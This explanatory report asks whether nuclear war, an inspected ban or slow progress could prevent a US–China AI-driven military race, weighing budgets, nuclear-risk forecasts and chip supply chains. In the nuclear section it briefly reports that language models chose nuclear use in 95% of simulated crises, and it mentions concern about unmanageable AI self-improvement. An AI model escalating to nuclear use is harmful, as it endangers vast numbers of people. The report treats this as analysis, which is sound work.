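# Would nuclear war, an inspected ban on AI, or slow progress prevent an AI-driven military race?

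## What is an AI-driven military race, and has one begun?

An AI-driven military race is a competition in which states use artificial intelligence (AI) to speed up weapons research, arms production and military operations because each fears falling behind. The states in question are mainly the United States and China. In many forecasts, such a race begins once AI can do most scientific and engineering work, and it raises the risk of war or of one state dominating the rest.

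The forecasts could fail for several reasons. A nuclear war, which nobody in the debate proposes as a policy, could destroy the industry on which advanced AI depends. States could ban advanced AI and inspect each other's facilities. Progress in AI could be too slow to change the military balance. Some scholars also argue that nuclear deterrence already removes the motive to race, since no lead in AI would make it safe to attack a nuclear power.

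A state's lead is how many months or years it is ahead of its rival, either in AI or in the military power built on AI. A state has a decisive military advantage if it could defeat or coerce all its rivals without unacceptable losses. Much of the dispute is about whether a lead in AI can grow into a decisive military advantage, and how fast.

### How a lead in AI could become a lead in arms

Industrialisation is the usual precedent for an AI-driven military race. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, describes it in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In 1790 Europe and India each had about a quarter of the world's manufacturing and China about a third. By 1900 Europe had 62% and China 6%, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80% of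 the world's land. Turning technology into power then took over a century and involved whole economies, but people who forecast an AI race assume it will happen much faster.

An AI-driven military race could begin with weapons design. Engineers develop a missile or a drone through repeated cycles of design, simulation, prototyping, testing and revision. AI can draft many designs at once and run simulations day and night, which shortens the early part of each cycle, but building and flying prototypes still takes nearly as long as before. Suppose a weapon needs three years of design and two of testing. If AI makes the design work ten times faster, the total falls by roughly half, from five years to 2.3.

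Cyber operations don't require building a prototype. An attacker needs only one usable mistake in a vast body of code, so a defender has to guard against all of them. In an interview for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, recorded in October 2025, Scharre pointed out that AI helps both sides, because whoever finds a flaw also knows what to patch. But many defenders leave known flaws open, and they hesitate to run an unpredictable program in their own networks. Attackers may be more willing to take that risk. A state with better models could therefore gain an advantage in cyber operations before it gained one anywhere else, perhaps within weeks of finishing a model.

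Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. When Scharre gave the interview, human pilots still controlled most drones over Ukraine by radio link. Ferguson (2026), in the opinion essay *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, argued that cheap chips now let manufacturers put capable AI inside each drone, which makes it less vulnerable to jamming, and that weapons with no people aboard can be smaller, faster and disposable. Scharre thinks the larger change will be in command. Armies have squads, platoons and battalions because no general can give orders to 10,000 soldiers one by one. Software might direct 10,000 drones as a single swarm, attacking from several sides and adjusting as the enemy moves. Scharre expects that shift to take several decades.

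These weapons matter only in large numbers, so a military race depends on factories as well as AI models. According to Ferguson, Ukraine expects to build ten million drones in 2026 and Chinese manufacturers eight to fifteen million, although the Chinese estimate is based on statistics about DJI, which makes mostly civilian drones. In December 2025 the Pentagon published a plan to reach 300,000 drones by 2027. AI and robots can raise a factory's output, and if they start building the machinery for new factories, output could compound. Until that happens, a state with slightly worse models and far more factories may have the stronger force.

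Forecasts of domination depend most on AI that speeds up AI research. Systems that write the code, run the experiments and propose the next ones would help a laboratory improve its models faster, and the improved models would speed up the research further. Researchers call a rapid acceleration like this an intelligence explosion. It might lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. A state that began a few months ahead might keep widening its lead, even though followers in most industries catch up by copying. It might then use its better models for weapons design, cyber operations and factories all at once. Ferguson reported in June 2026 that Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, had voiced concern that its models might be approaching unmanageable levels of self-improvement.

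Before armed forces can benefit from a gain in AI, they must buy the system, test it, train soldiers to use it and change how units fight. This spread of a technology from laboratories into actual use is called diffusion, and the case against a race depends largely on diffusion being slow.

### Three contests under one name

People who speak of "the AI race" may have any of three contests in mind.

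AI companies compete for customers and revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States and DeepSeek in China each try to release better or cheaper models than the others. This competition can happen without any army taking part.

Armed forces compete to adopt AI. Two rivals in this competition may have access to much the same technology, and the advantage goes to whichever learns to use it. Scharre gives the examples of the tank and the aeroplane, where learning how to use them mattered more than having them first.

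States might also compete for a decisive military advantage, one so large that no rival could resist. In that contest, a lead of a few months could matter a great deal, and a government that expected to lose might take very large risks to keep from losing.

Politicians seldom say which kind of race they mean. In September 2026 CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* quoted the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, as warning that rushed regulation would make the United States "lose the race to China", and President Trump as writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Neither explained what winning would mean. Scholars are not much more precise. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, allows each contributor to use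 "race" in a different sense, and it cites an article that counts five separate races between the United States and China.

Confusing these contests leads people to take evidence of one for evidence of another. A new chatbot does not show that a government wants to dominate the world, and neither does a new drone unit. Signs of a bid for decisive advantage would include a large state-run AI programme, chips diverted from commercial users to the military, or war plans based on the assumption that the first side to reach some level of AI will win.

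The contests are connected, mainly because armed forces buy from the same companies. According to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), Anthropic wanted contractual assurances that the military would not use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be free to use it in any way it considered lawful. Trump then tried to stop federal agencies from using Claude, and Anthropic sued. The government would have had less reason to fight over these terms if its own supply of AI had been secure.

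### What makes a race destabilising

A race is destabilising, whatever it costs, when it gives states more reason to strike first, cut corners on safety or escalate in a crisis. If two armies replaced all their supply trucks with self-driving ones, both might spend tens of billions of dollars without having any more reason to attack. If one side came close to tracking all of the other's missile submarines, the danger could be much greater even if the two sides spent less.

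A government might attack a rival because of what it believes AI can do, even if the belief is wrong. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Karl Mueller separates what artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks) can do from what leaders think it can do. Even if it were technically impossible to destroy a country's nuclear arsenal with AGI's help, a government that feared its rival was about to do so might attack first, without waiting to learn whether the threat was real.

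Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks the pace of competition is itself the danger, because companies and states in a hurry skimp on safety and security, and the consequences grow as the systems become more powerful. Scharre similarly worries that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, may accept more risk and deploy drones with a high failure rate, either because it feels behind or because an order has come from the top. He thinks an accident between two autonomous vessels near Taiwan would probably not start a war by itself, but would put leaders under pressure to look strong.

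Speed could also drive a race. Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors let machines make decisions faster but less well than people would. Each side might have to automate because the other had. Scharre compares the result to a "flash crash", in which trading programs react to one another and send share prices down within minutes. Exchanges can suspend trading when that happens, but battles have no equivalent safeguard.

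AI also makes military strength harder to judge. A state can count another's ships and tanks, but Scharre told the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, that it cannot judge the quality of a swarm's software without fighting. Two governments may then both believe they would win, which makes war more likely.

Some arguments suggest that new technology, or even a faster race, could reduce the danger. Satellites and better analysis let the United States see Russia's invasion of Ukraine coming and warn its allies, and drones make it hard for either army there to gather troops for a surprise assault. Sarah Kreps contends that the most dangerous time is the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when nobody knows how far a rival has got, and that a faster and more open race might shorten it. The weak point in her argument is openness, because states have reasons to hide what they think has put them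 ahead, or that they think they are behind.

### The case that there is no race

Scharre told 80,000 Hours that the present competition is "clearly not an arms race". Academics use that term for military spending that rises above normal levels because two countries are competing with each other, as when the European powers built battleships in the early twentieth century. The Pentagon had no good figure for its AI spending, so Bloomberg had gone through its budget a couple of years earlier and estimated that AI made up about 1% of spending. Scharre disagreed with officials who called AI their top priority, saying that the Joint Strike Fighter was.

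Scharre describes an "adoption competition" rather than an arms race. Suppose the best American laboratories are six to twelve months ahead of the best Chinese ones, but the US military is five or perhaps ten years behind the frontier in using AI. The laboratories' lead then gives the US no advantage on the battlefield, because both armed forces could have far better AI than they are using. The outcome depends on which of them reorganises itself sooner.

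The record of US drone programmes supports this. The Biden administration's Replicator initiative aimed to buy thousands of cheap drones, mostly for the Pacific. It struggled to meet its targets for getting drones to units, and the Pentagon moved it to Special Operations Command in late 2025, as DroneXL (2026) reported. The technology existed, but the Pentagon could not buy and field it on schedule.

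Scharre's argument is strongest for capabilities that need factories, training and new doctrine, and weaker for cyber operations, where a government can use a new model almost at once. The argument would also weaken if AI sped up adoption by writing the software and running the tests that now delay it. The 1% figure leaves out most of the cost of developing AI, because companies pay for that and the military buys the finished product. A contest for decisive advantage could therefore start in commercial data centres while defence budgets barely changed.

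### What Washington has asked for, and what it has got

Bloomberg's estimate is also out of date. In April 2026 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for fiscal year 2027 for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the successor to Replicator, which had received $225.9 million the year before. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) described this as apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office. The administration also requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. Together the two requests total about $100 billion, or 7% of a proposed defence budget of roughly $1.5 trillion. Some of the drone spending would not go to AI, so the comparison with 1% is loose. Even so, spending on this scale would be hard to describe as merely adopting a useful tool.

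Congress has not provided the $54.6 billion requested for drones or the $46 billion requested for AI infrastructure. Only $1 billion of the drone money was in the regular budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The other $53.6 billion and the AI money depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending by simple majority. In December 2026 the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that a big defence reconciliation bill was probably dead, though he still hoped to reach $1.5 trillion for defence by other means, according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*. The Senate Appropriations Committee has offered $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That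 is about 0.6% of the committee's bill.

The 0.6% leaves out a good deal of AI inside other programmes, and nobody has published a reliable total. AiF's *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники*, a Russian news report on a study by the US Government Accountability Office, lists ten projects, including sensors to help a new infantry vehicle spot enemy drones and a set of AI agents for Cyber Command.

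The growth in the overall US defence budget also does not show whether an AI-driven military race has begun. The request for 2027 is 42% above the 2026 budget, an abnormally large increase. But the United States fought a war with Iran in 2026, and much of the new money would replace munitions and build missile defences. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists Russia, Iran and North Korea alongside China as reasons to spend. It puts defence spending under the committee's plan at 3.22% of national income, well below the Cold War average.

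The clearest change in organisation is Hegseth's plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which he announced on September 30, 2026. It would bring the services' scattered drone work under one four-star headquarters. The officials in charge set deadlines on November 30. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that they want to send Trump a nominee for commander by January 7 and to have the command in initial operation by October 1, 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that Trump could create the command without a new law, but the Senate would have to confirm the commander, and the special buying powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. The Senate Armed Services Committee has drafted its own version with narrower powers. Support in Congress looked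 doubtful in December, judging from Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

The plan fits Scharre's description rather well, because the Pentagon has decided that it adopts drones too slowly and is reorganising to adopt them faster. The description also fits the June 2026 memo in which Trump told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to speed up their use of AI, while requiring a new directive on autonomous weapons and respect for the chain of command.

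### What is known of Chinese aims and spending

The Star's *The AI race* (2026) reports that China's leaders want a modernised military by 2035 and a "world-class" one by 2049. RAND (2026) describes the goal as matching or surpassing the US military by mid-century, with AI at the centre of the effort. China calls this "intelligentization". At a Politburo study session in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for wider military use of unmanned intelligent technologies and, in time, an "intelligent military system", according to Xinhua's official account, *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026). He also pressed the PLA to meet its goals for 2027, the centenary of its founding.

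The PLA's public requests to suppliers give the best view of what it is buying. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. Many were aimed at particular American strengths, such as requests for ways to find US ships and submarines and to counter US satellites. The PLA also wanted software to help commanders make decisions, partly to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officers. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

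So the PLA does react to the United States, as the academic definition of an arms race requires. But most requests had modest budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and the researchers found none for a major weapon system. They wrote elsewhere, in a passage that Hvylya quotes, that the PLA is "not waiting for AI breakthroughs". It is running many cheap experiments, as an organisation does when it expects gradual gains. A government convinced that one breakthrough would decide everything would more likely concentrate its money on reaching it. But Probasco and colleagues saw only unclassified documents, and a secret programme of that kind would not appear in them.

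Dollar estimates of Chinese military AI spending are old. CSET used contracts awarded in 2020 to estimate that China spent at least $1.6 billion a year, and found that about 1.9% of public contracts involved AI or autonomy. That spending may have equalled or exceeded America's at the time, though the South China Morning Post noted that secrecy on both sides made any comparison uncertain.

China's declared defence budget for 2026 rose by 7%, according to Newsbeast's *Η Κίνα προχωρά σε νέα αύξηση του αμυντικού προϋπολογισμού κατά 7%*, a Greek report based on the French news agency AFP. This is normal for China, whose declared budget has grown by 7 to 8% every year since 2016. The declared budget is about $277 billion, but the Pentagon believes the true figure is 40 to 90% higher, or as much as $526 billion, according to UNN's *China declared a defense budget of $277 billion for 2026*. China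 may already spend more than the United States on military equipment. Long Term Strategy Group, a Washington consultancy, estimated that China's military bought $158 billion of equipment in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon, according to a summary of its study in *China outspent US on military equipment for third straight year* (2026). Those purchases include ships and missiles, and nothing published shows how much of the money went to AI.

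The United States and China are competing to adopt AI, and each is watching the other. The Pentagon requested spending far above the normal level for 2027, but Congress has not yet approved that much, and China's published budgets do not yet show a similar rise. No public document shows either government making an all-out bid for decisive military advantage, though secrecy makes this weak evidence that neither is doing so. There is clearer evidence of a motive to race. Leading American politicians already talk as if second place would be a disaster, and Chinese officials regard calls for a slowdown as an American attempt to stay ahead. If Congress funded requests as large as the one for 2027 and China responded with similar increases, the competition would meet Scharre's definition within a few years.

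### Three tests for anything that might prevent it

No future event can prevent a competition to adopt AI that has already begun. What an event might still prevent is its growth into a destabilising race for decisive advantage. To do that it has to pass three tests:

- It must come in time, before one state has gained a decisive advantage or the race has led to war.
- It must stop the race. An event that slows one competitor while the others carry on, or that drives the work into secret laboratories, does not pass.
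- The race must stay stopped. If states rebuild their industry or abandon a treaty after ten years and start again, the event has only postponed the race.

The chance that an event prevents the race is the product of three probabilities:

P(prevented) = P(in time) × P(stops it, if in time) × P(lasts, if in time and stops it)

The conditions matter because the steps affect one another. A treaty that governments rush to sign in time may have weaker inspections, and so be less likely to last, than one they negotiate over many years. Each probability therefore has to assume that the earlier steps succeeded and account for how they would have succeeded.

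As an invented example, an event might have a 50% chance of coming in time, a 60% chance of stopping the race if it does, and a 50% chance of keeping it stopped after that. Its chance of preventing the race would then be only 15% (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5), even though no single step is unlikely.

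## How likely is a nuclear war before AI transforms military power?

A nuclear war could prevent an AI-driven military race only if it came first. The chance of that depends on how likely nuclear war is each year and how many years remain before AI changes the military balance.

### What forecasters have estimated

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest survey, reported in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024). It asked 110 experts on nuclear policy and 41 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, for the probability that by 2045 one or more incidents involving nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The median participant spent nine hours on this survey and a follow-up.

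The median expert answered 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. A sample of 401 members of the US public gave 10%. Estimates varied widely within each group. The middle half of the experts ranged from 1% to 18.5%, and the middle half of the superforecasters from 0.15% to 2.3%. People with high estimates cited conflicts between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and the weakening of arms control. People with low estimates cited the long success of deterrence, and some doubted that a war would kill 10 million people unless the two sides attacked major cities.

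Superforecasters have the better record, but most of the evidence for their skill comes from forecasts made one to six months ahead. There is little evidence that they are as skilled at forecasting twenty years ahead.

Williams and colleagues also gathered older surveys and converted the answers into yearly rates. The table shows some of these rates alongside their own results, converted in the same way.

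| Event | Who answered | Median | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear attack within 10 years | 79 security experts, 2005 | 20% | 2.2% |
| Use of nuclear weapons in combat by 2047 | 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | 29% | 0.68% |
| More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 110 experts, 2024 | 5% | about 0.25% |
| More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 41 superforecasters, 2024 | 1% | about 0.05% |
| Death of at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 | 12 experts, 2022 | 3.4% | 0.12% |
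| Death of at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 | 88 superforecasters, 2022 | 1.8% | 0.06% |

The first two rates are too high to use here, because a single bomb would not stop AI development. Even 10 million deaths might not stop it if they occurred outside the countries that lead in AI. If such a catastrophe happened, experts typically gave a 15% chance that the cause would be a conflict between India and Pakistan, neither of which leads in AI. The superforecasters' answers are also hard to reconcile. The 2022 group gave the death of a tenth of humanity a slightly higher probability than the 2024 group gave 10 million deaths, which makes sense only if the danger fell between 2022 and 2024.

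Newer surveys mostly measure mood. In late 2025, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, surveyed 447 strategists and foresight specialists, and 22% expected a state or terrorist group to use a nuclear weapon within ten years (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, *Welcome to 2036*, 2026). That figure is the share of respondents who expected nuclear use, not a 22% probability of it. The share who expected no use rose from 52% to 78% in a year, and it is hard to believe that the danger itself changed so much. In a UN survey a few months later, 76% expected a large-scale war to affect a large part of humanity within seven years, but the question was not specifically about nuclear war (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN survey shows rising fears of major war*).

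Forecasters on Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2027, will a nuclear device be detonated* put the chance at about 29%, but the question seems to count nuclear tests as well as acts of war. Correio do Estado's *Ele venceu o Prêmio Nobel de Física e agora fez alerta severo* reports that in April 2026 the physicist David Gross, who shared a Nobel Prize in 2004, put the risk of nuclear war at about 2% a year. Gross called this a personal assessment rather than a scientific forecast.

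### How far to trust the numbers

Some scholars reject such estimates entirely. Beres argues in *The difficulty of predicting a nuclear war* that a probability has to come from the frequency of past events, and that there has never been a nuclear war to count. Beres does not count Hiroshima and Nagasaki because they were attacks within an otherwise conventional war.

Rival states have had nuclear weapons since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and 77 years have passed without a nuclear war. If the risk had been 5% a year, the chance of avoiding war for that long would have been only 2%. At 2% a year it would have been 21%, and at 0.5% a year, 68%. This record therefore makes very high rates implausible, but it doesn't help us choose between 0.5% and 0.05%.

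Near misses don't narrow the range of estimates, because nobody knows how close each one came to nuclear war. A commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* counted 21 close calls and 22 accidents with nuclear weapons between 1948 and 2010, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*. President Kennedy guessed that the Cuban missile crisis had a one in three chance of ending in nuclear war. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026) cites that guess and a 2022 US estimate of a 50% chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. Both figures are guesses about the worst moments of a crisis, and nobody can check them afterwards.

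Experts disagree just as much when they consider the same crisis. In workshops for the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), 36 specialists and forecasters considered invented crises set in 2029, each of which had already killed 25 people, and estimated the chance of each further step up to a nuclear attack on a US state. For one crisis between the United States and China, the highest and lowest estimates of such an attack differed by twenty orders of magnitude. One participant's figures implied that the crisis had about a 1 in 11 chance of leading to all-out nuclear war, while another's implied a chance of about one in a billion trillion.

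Part of that gap means little, since nobody can tell one tiny probability from another. But the disagreement was still enormous without the extreme answers, and participants' field of expertise was unrelated to their estimates. In about two-thirds of cases, their figures implied that a nuclear war would be more likely to stop after a limited first use than to escalate to full-scale nuclear war. A limited war might leave most of the AI industry standing.

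### From a yearly chance to a chance in time

If the chance of nuclear war is *p* in every year, the chance of at least one within *T* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*

Here 1 − *p* is the chance of getting through one year without a nuclear war, and raising it to the power *T* gives the chance of getting through all *T* years without one.

| Yearly chance | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
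|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (median superforecaster) | 0.25% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 0.25% (median expert) | 1.2% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| 0.5% (median member of the public) | 2.5% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 2% (Gross) | 9.6% | 18% | 33% |

If AI transforms military power within five years, there is a 90% chance that it does so before any nuclear war, even at Gross's rate. If that takes twenty years, the chance that nuclear war comes first is one in three at Gross's rate, but only one in twenty at the median expert's rate. The argument from nuclear war therefore has much force only if AI progresses slowly. Someone who expects very powerful AI by the early 2030s should give it little weight.

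The formula treats every year as equally dangerous, but the danger is concentrated in crises. The median expert who answered Williams and colleagues' questions about China put the chance of an invasion of Taiwan by 2030 at 25%, and thought that an invasion would multiply the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 2.3. That would raise an estimate of 5% to about 11.5%. Much of the total risk might fall within a few months, possibly when one government thinks another is about to pull ahead in AI.

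### Could the race itself cause a nuclear war?

War destroys things that both sides value, so in principle there is always a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon explained why rational governments might fight anyway. One of his reasons, the commitment problem, fits an AI race closely. A state that expects its rival to overtake it can agree on a fair settlement today, but it cannot trust the rival to honor the agreement once the rival is much stronger. It may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a chance of winning.

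Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. Fighting now is therefore worth 40 to either state (0.5 × 100 − 10). But one state, the leader, will soon have AI good enough to cut its rival's chance of winning to 5%. Fighting would then be worth −5 to the rival, so the leader could take everything without resistance. The leader could promise now to leave its rival 45, which both would prefer to war, but nothing would make it keep the promise. The rival has to choose between 40 from a war now and nothing later, so it attacks.

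Nuclear weapons change this calculation because they make war so destructive. If each side lost 80 in the war instead of 10, fighting now would be worth −30, and the weaker state would do better to give in. A preventive nuclear war makes sense only to a government that thinks domination by its rival would be about as bad as the war, or that expects its first strike to destroy most of the rival's weapons. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, but it did not start a preventive war against the Soviet Union.

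That one reassuring case doesn't rule out the danger. Bunn includes prevention among the motives for using nuclear weapons first, meaning that a leader strikes to stop an adversary from acquiring dangerous capabilities. In a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz argues that even the state more likely to win an AI race might strike, to bring its chance of losing as close to zero as possible. The temptation would be greatest if new technology threatened a state's second strike, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. That state would have to act before the technology was ready, though it might try sabotage first.

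AI could also lead to war by making a rival's strength hard to judge, and secrecy makes it harder. A state with a new weapon may be unable to prove that the weapon works without showing its rival how to counter it, so the rival may refuse to back down.

Leaders may misjudge the situation because they would be deciding under great stress, about capabilities that had not existed a year earlier, with no similar episode to learn from. Their interests may also differ from their country's. A ruler who faces losing office may accept a risk of war that the population would not. That has always been true, and AI may not make it much worse, although a period of frightening change could strengthen national pride and make concessions harder to justify to the public.

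AI could also make war less likely, for instance by helping governments check that others are keeping their promises. But when the starting risk is low, uncertainty about whether AI will raise or lower it is still worrying, because the risk can rise much further than it can fall. Suppose the race is equally likely to cut a yearly risk of 0.25% to 0.025% or to raise it to 2.5%, a tenfold change either way. The average of the two results is about 1.3%, five times the original risk.

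### Would people or machines start it?

In a widely reported experiment by researchers at King's College London, language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises, but AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) makes a good case that no government will let a model decide whether to launch. There are no data from past nuclear wars on which to train one, and an enemy might deceive it with false inputs. Leaders also don't want to give up the most important decision they could ever make. US law calls for a human in the loop, and in 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch. Among the 9,000 PLA requests that Probasco and colleagues studied, none concerned nuclear decisions.

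The Nobel laureates who met at the Vatican in July 2026 were more worried, warning that the combination of AI and nuclear weapons was rapidly eroding human control (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, *AI for peace*, 2026). The two positions are closer than they look, because a president can keep sole authority to launch and still depend on software to understand what is happening. Slovic and Lin think current systems could cause a war by amplifying leaders' blind spots, speeding up escalation and flooding them with information (*AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, 2026).

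AI Frontiers says AI could also lead people into a war through a false belief about who benefits from attacking first. Before 1914, many people thought railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker. This belief encouraged a rush to war, but the same technologies then produced years of stalemate in the trenches. Many people now hold a similar belief about AI.

AI could also shorten the time leaders have to respond to an attack. They have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify a warning of incoming missiles and decide on a response. Gliding missiles that use AI to manoeuvre around sensors could reduce that to less than ten minutes. The lost time matters most to a state that fears losing its weapons on the ground, since a government with missile submarines at sea can wait and still retaliate.

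Williams and colleagues asked experts and superforecasters how much the risk of catastrophe would fall if the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France agreed on how to assess AI in nuclear command systems and suspended the riskiest uses. The median expert estimated that it would fall by 20%, and the median superforecaster by 7%. Neither estimate covers the danger from an AI-driven military race as a whole.

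### A war that the race causes

A nuclear war caused by the race could not have prevented the race. It would be one of the outcomes that forecasters of a race warn about. It might still end the race, but it would come too late to pass the first test.

Only nuclear wars with causes other than the AI race support the argument. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war within ten years is 5%, and the race accounts for two of those five percentage points. The relevant chance is then 3%. If the race became more dangerous and raised the total to 10%, the relevant chance would still be 3%.

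If AI transforms military power in ten years, the median expert's estimate of the rate of nuclear war implies at most a 2.5% chance that one happens first. The chance that a nuclear war prevents an AI-driven military race is lower, because that figure includes wars that the race provokes and wars that leave the leading AI powers untouched. Historians might struggle to tell whether the race provoked a particular war. For example, China's claim to Taiwan is far older than modern AI, but its leaders could decide to invade in a particular year because they feared that American AI would soon put the island out of reach.

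## How far would a nuclear war set AI development back?

Even if a nuclear war came early enough, it would stop the race only if it destroyed something that AI development depends on and that the survivors could not soon replace.

The damage would vary greatly with the size of the war. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) sets out four cases: a single explosion, 150 warheads in a war between regional powers, 400 in a moderate exchange, and 2,000 in a large one between major powers. It does not estimate what each case would do to an economy. The National Academies acknowledge that researchers lack the data and models to link a particular war to particular effects on society.

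### What advanced AI depends on

AI companies need compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply for training and running models. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all the most advanced chips. SK Hynix and Samsung, two of the three main makers of the memory used with these chips, are South Korean. The most advanced factories print their finest circuits with lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can build. The chips run in data centres, which need a large and steady supply of electricity. The industry also needs a fairly small number of highly skilled people, investors willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and international trade.

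A process that needs all its inputs at once is easy to interrupt. Suppose chipmaking depended on ten inputs, and each independently had an 80% chance of being available after a war. The chance of having all ten would be 11% (0.8^10).

The table outlines how three kinds of nuclear war might affect each input. *Global Nuclear Effects* (Stoutland, Jaworek and Williams, 2025), a review for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, found that most studies model all-out war and few cover limited nuclear use or countries that aren't attacked. The first two columns are therefore mostly judgment.

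| What AI needs | Limited war (a few weapons) | Regional war (India and Pakistan) | All-out war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | Keep running unless fighting reaches Taiwan or South Korea | Keep running at higher cost | Stop, even where the buildings survive |
| Lithography machines | Late deliveries | Little change | Production ends and spare parts run out |
| Electricity | Local blackouts, perhaps wider ones | Little change outside the region | Blackouts of months or years |
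| Data centres | Most survive | Survive | Many lost, the rest without power |
| Skilled people | Few deaths, but many flee the cities | Safe unless famine spreads | Heavy losses, since most live in cities |
| Capital | Markets crash, governments may step in | Markets fall | Money may lose its value |
| Trade | Stops near the fighting | Food exporters may ban exports | Collapses |

### What the Iran war did to chipmaking

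The 2026 Iran war tested the supply of chips without damaging the factories that make them. Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz mostly stopped after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February. This cut off a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas and about a third of its helium, which chipmakers use to cool silicon wafers. Gas prices rose by about 70% in Europe and Asia. Helium prices doubled, according to figures from the rating agency Fitch in The American Prospect (2026).

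About six weeks into the Iran war, the research group Epoch AI judged in *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) that chip production would probably continue even if the Strait of Hormuz stayed closed for many more months. The danger to TSMC had looked serious because Taiwan gets 30 to 40% of its electricity from gas. TSMC used about 8% of Taiwan's electricity in 2024, but this cost it only $3 billion, less than 3% of its revenue, and its operating profit was more than half of revenue. Electricity prices would have had to rise well over tenfold to threaten production. Chipmakers also need helium, but they can pay far more for it than hospitals and laboratories can.

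The rest of Taiwan's economy was less secure. *Estimating the cascading global impacts of gas disruptions in Qatar* (2026) modelled the loss of Qatar's gas and found unusually high losses per head in Taiwan. The United States and Australia also export gas, but neither could immediately replace Qatar's supply. Extra gas would not necessarily bring extra helium, because few gas fields contain enough helium to be worth extracting. These findings are compatible with Epoch AI's, because when chipmakers outbid other buyers for scarce supplies, the shortage falls on those buyers.

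Epoch AI was more worried about data centres planned for Europe and Asia but not yet built. A 10 to 20% rise in total costs could stop some projects, although the United States might eventually host the ones that moved. Iran attacked several data centres in the Gulf states, and the loss of oil income threatened Gulf investment in AI. That investment was worth tens of billions of dollars a year, in an industry that might soon spend more than $1 trillion.

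Chipmakers could cope because markets still worked and someone still had gas and helium to sell. A large nuclear war could disrupt the markets and leave no one with supplies to sell. Ships might not sail, and sellers might refuse a currency whose value they doubted. Stoutland and colleagues note that insurers already exclude nuclear war from their standard policies.

### If war stopped production in Taiwan

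A war over Taiwan could stop the island's chip factories even if nobody used a nuclear weapon. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that one side would probably destroy much of the island's chip industry, leaving everyone without access to it. China might capture some of TSMC's technology, but much of the company's advantage lies in what its engineers know, and they might not cooperate.

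If a war destroyed TSMC's factories in Taiwan, both the United States and China would slow down, but the United States could keep its lead. TSMC mainly supplies American companies, but China also depends on Taiwan for much of its compute, and in a war Washington would almost certainly stop selling it chips and crack down on smuggling. The United States would still have TSMC's factory in Arizona, whatever Intel could make, and a larger stock of chips already in use. China's own factories might come through the war in better shape, but they lag well behind TSMC. The United States might lose its lead if a settlement left the factories in Taiwan standing and gave China access to them.

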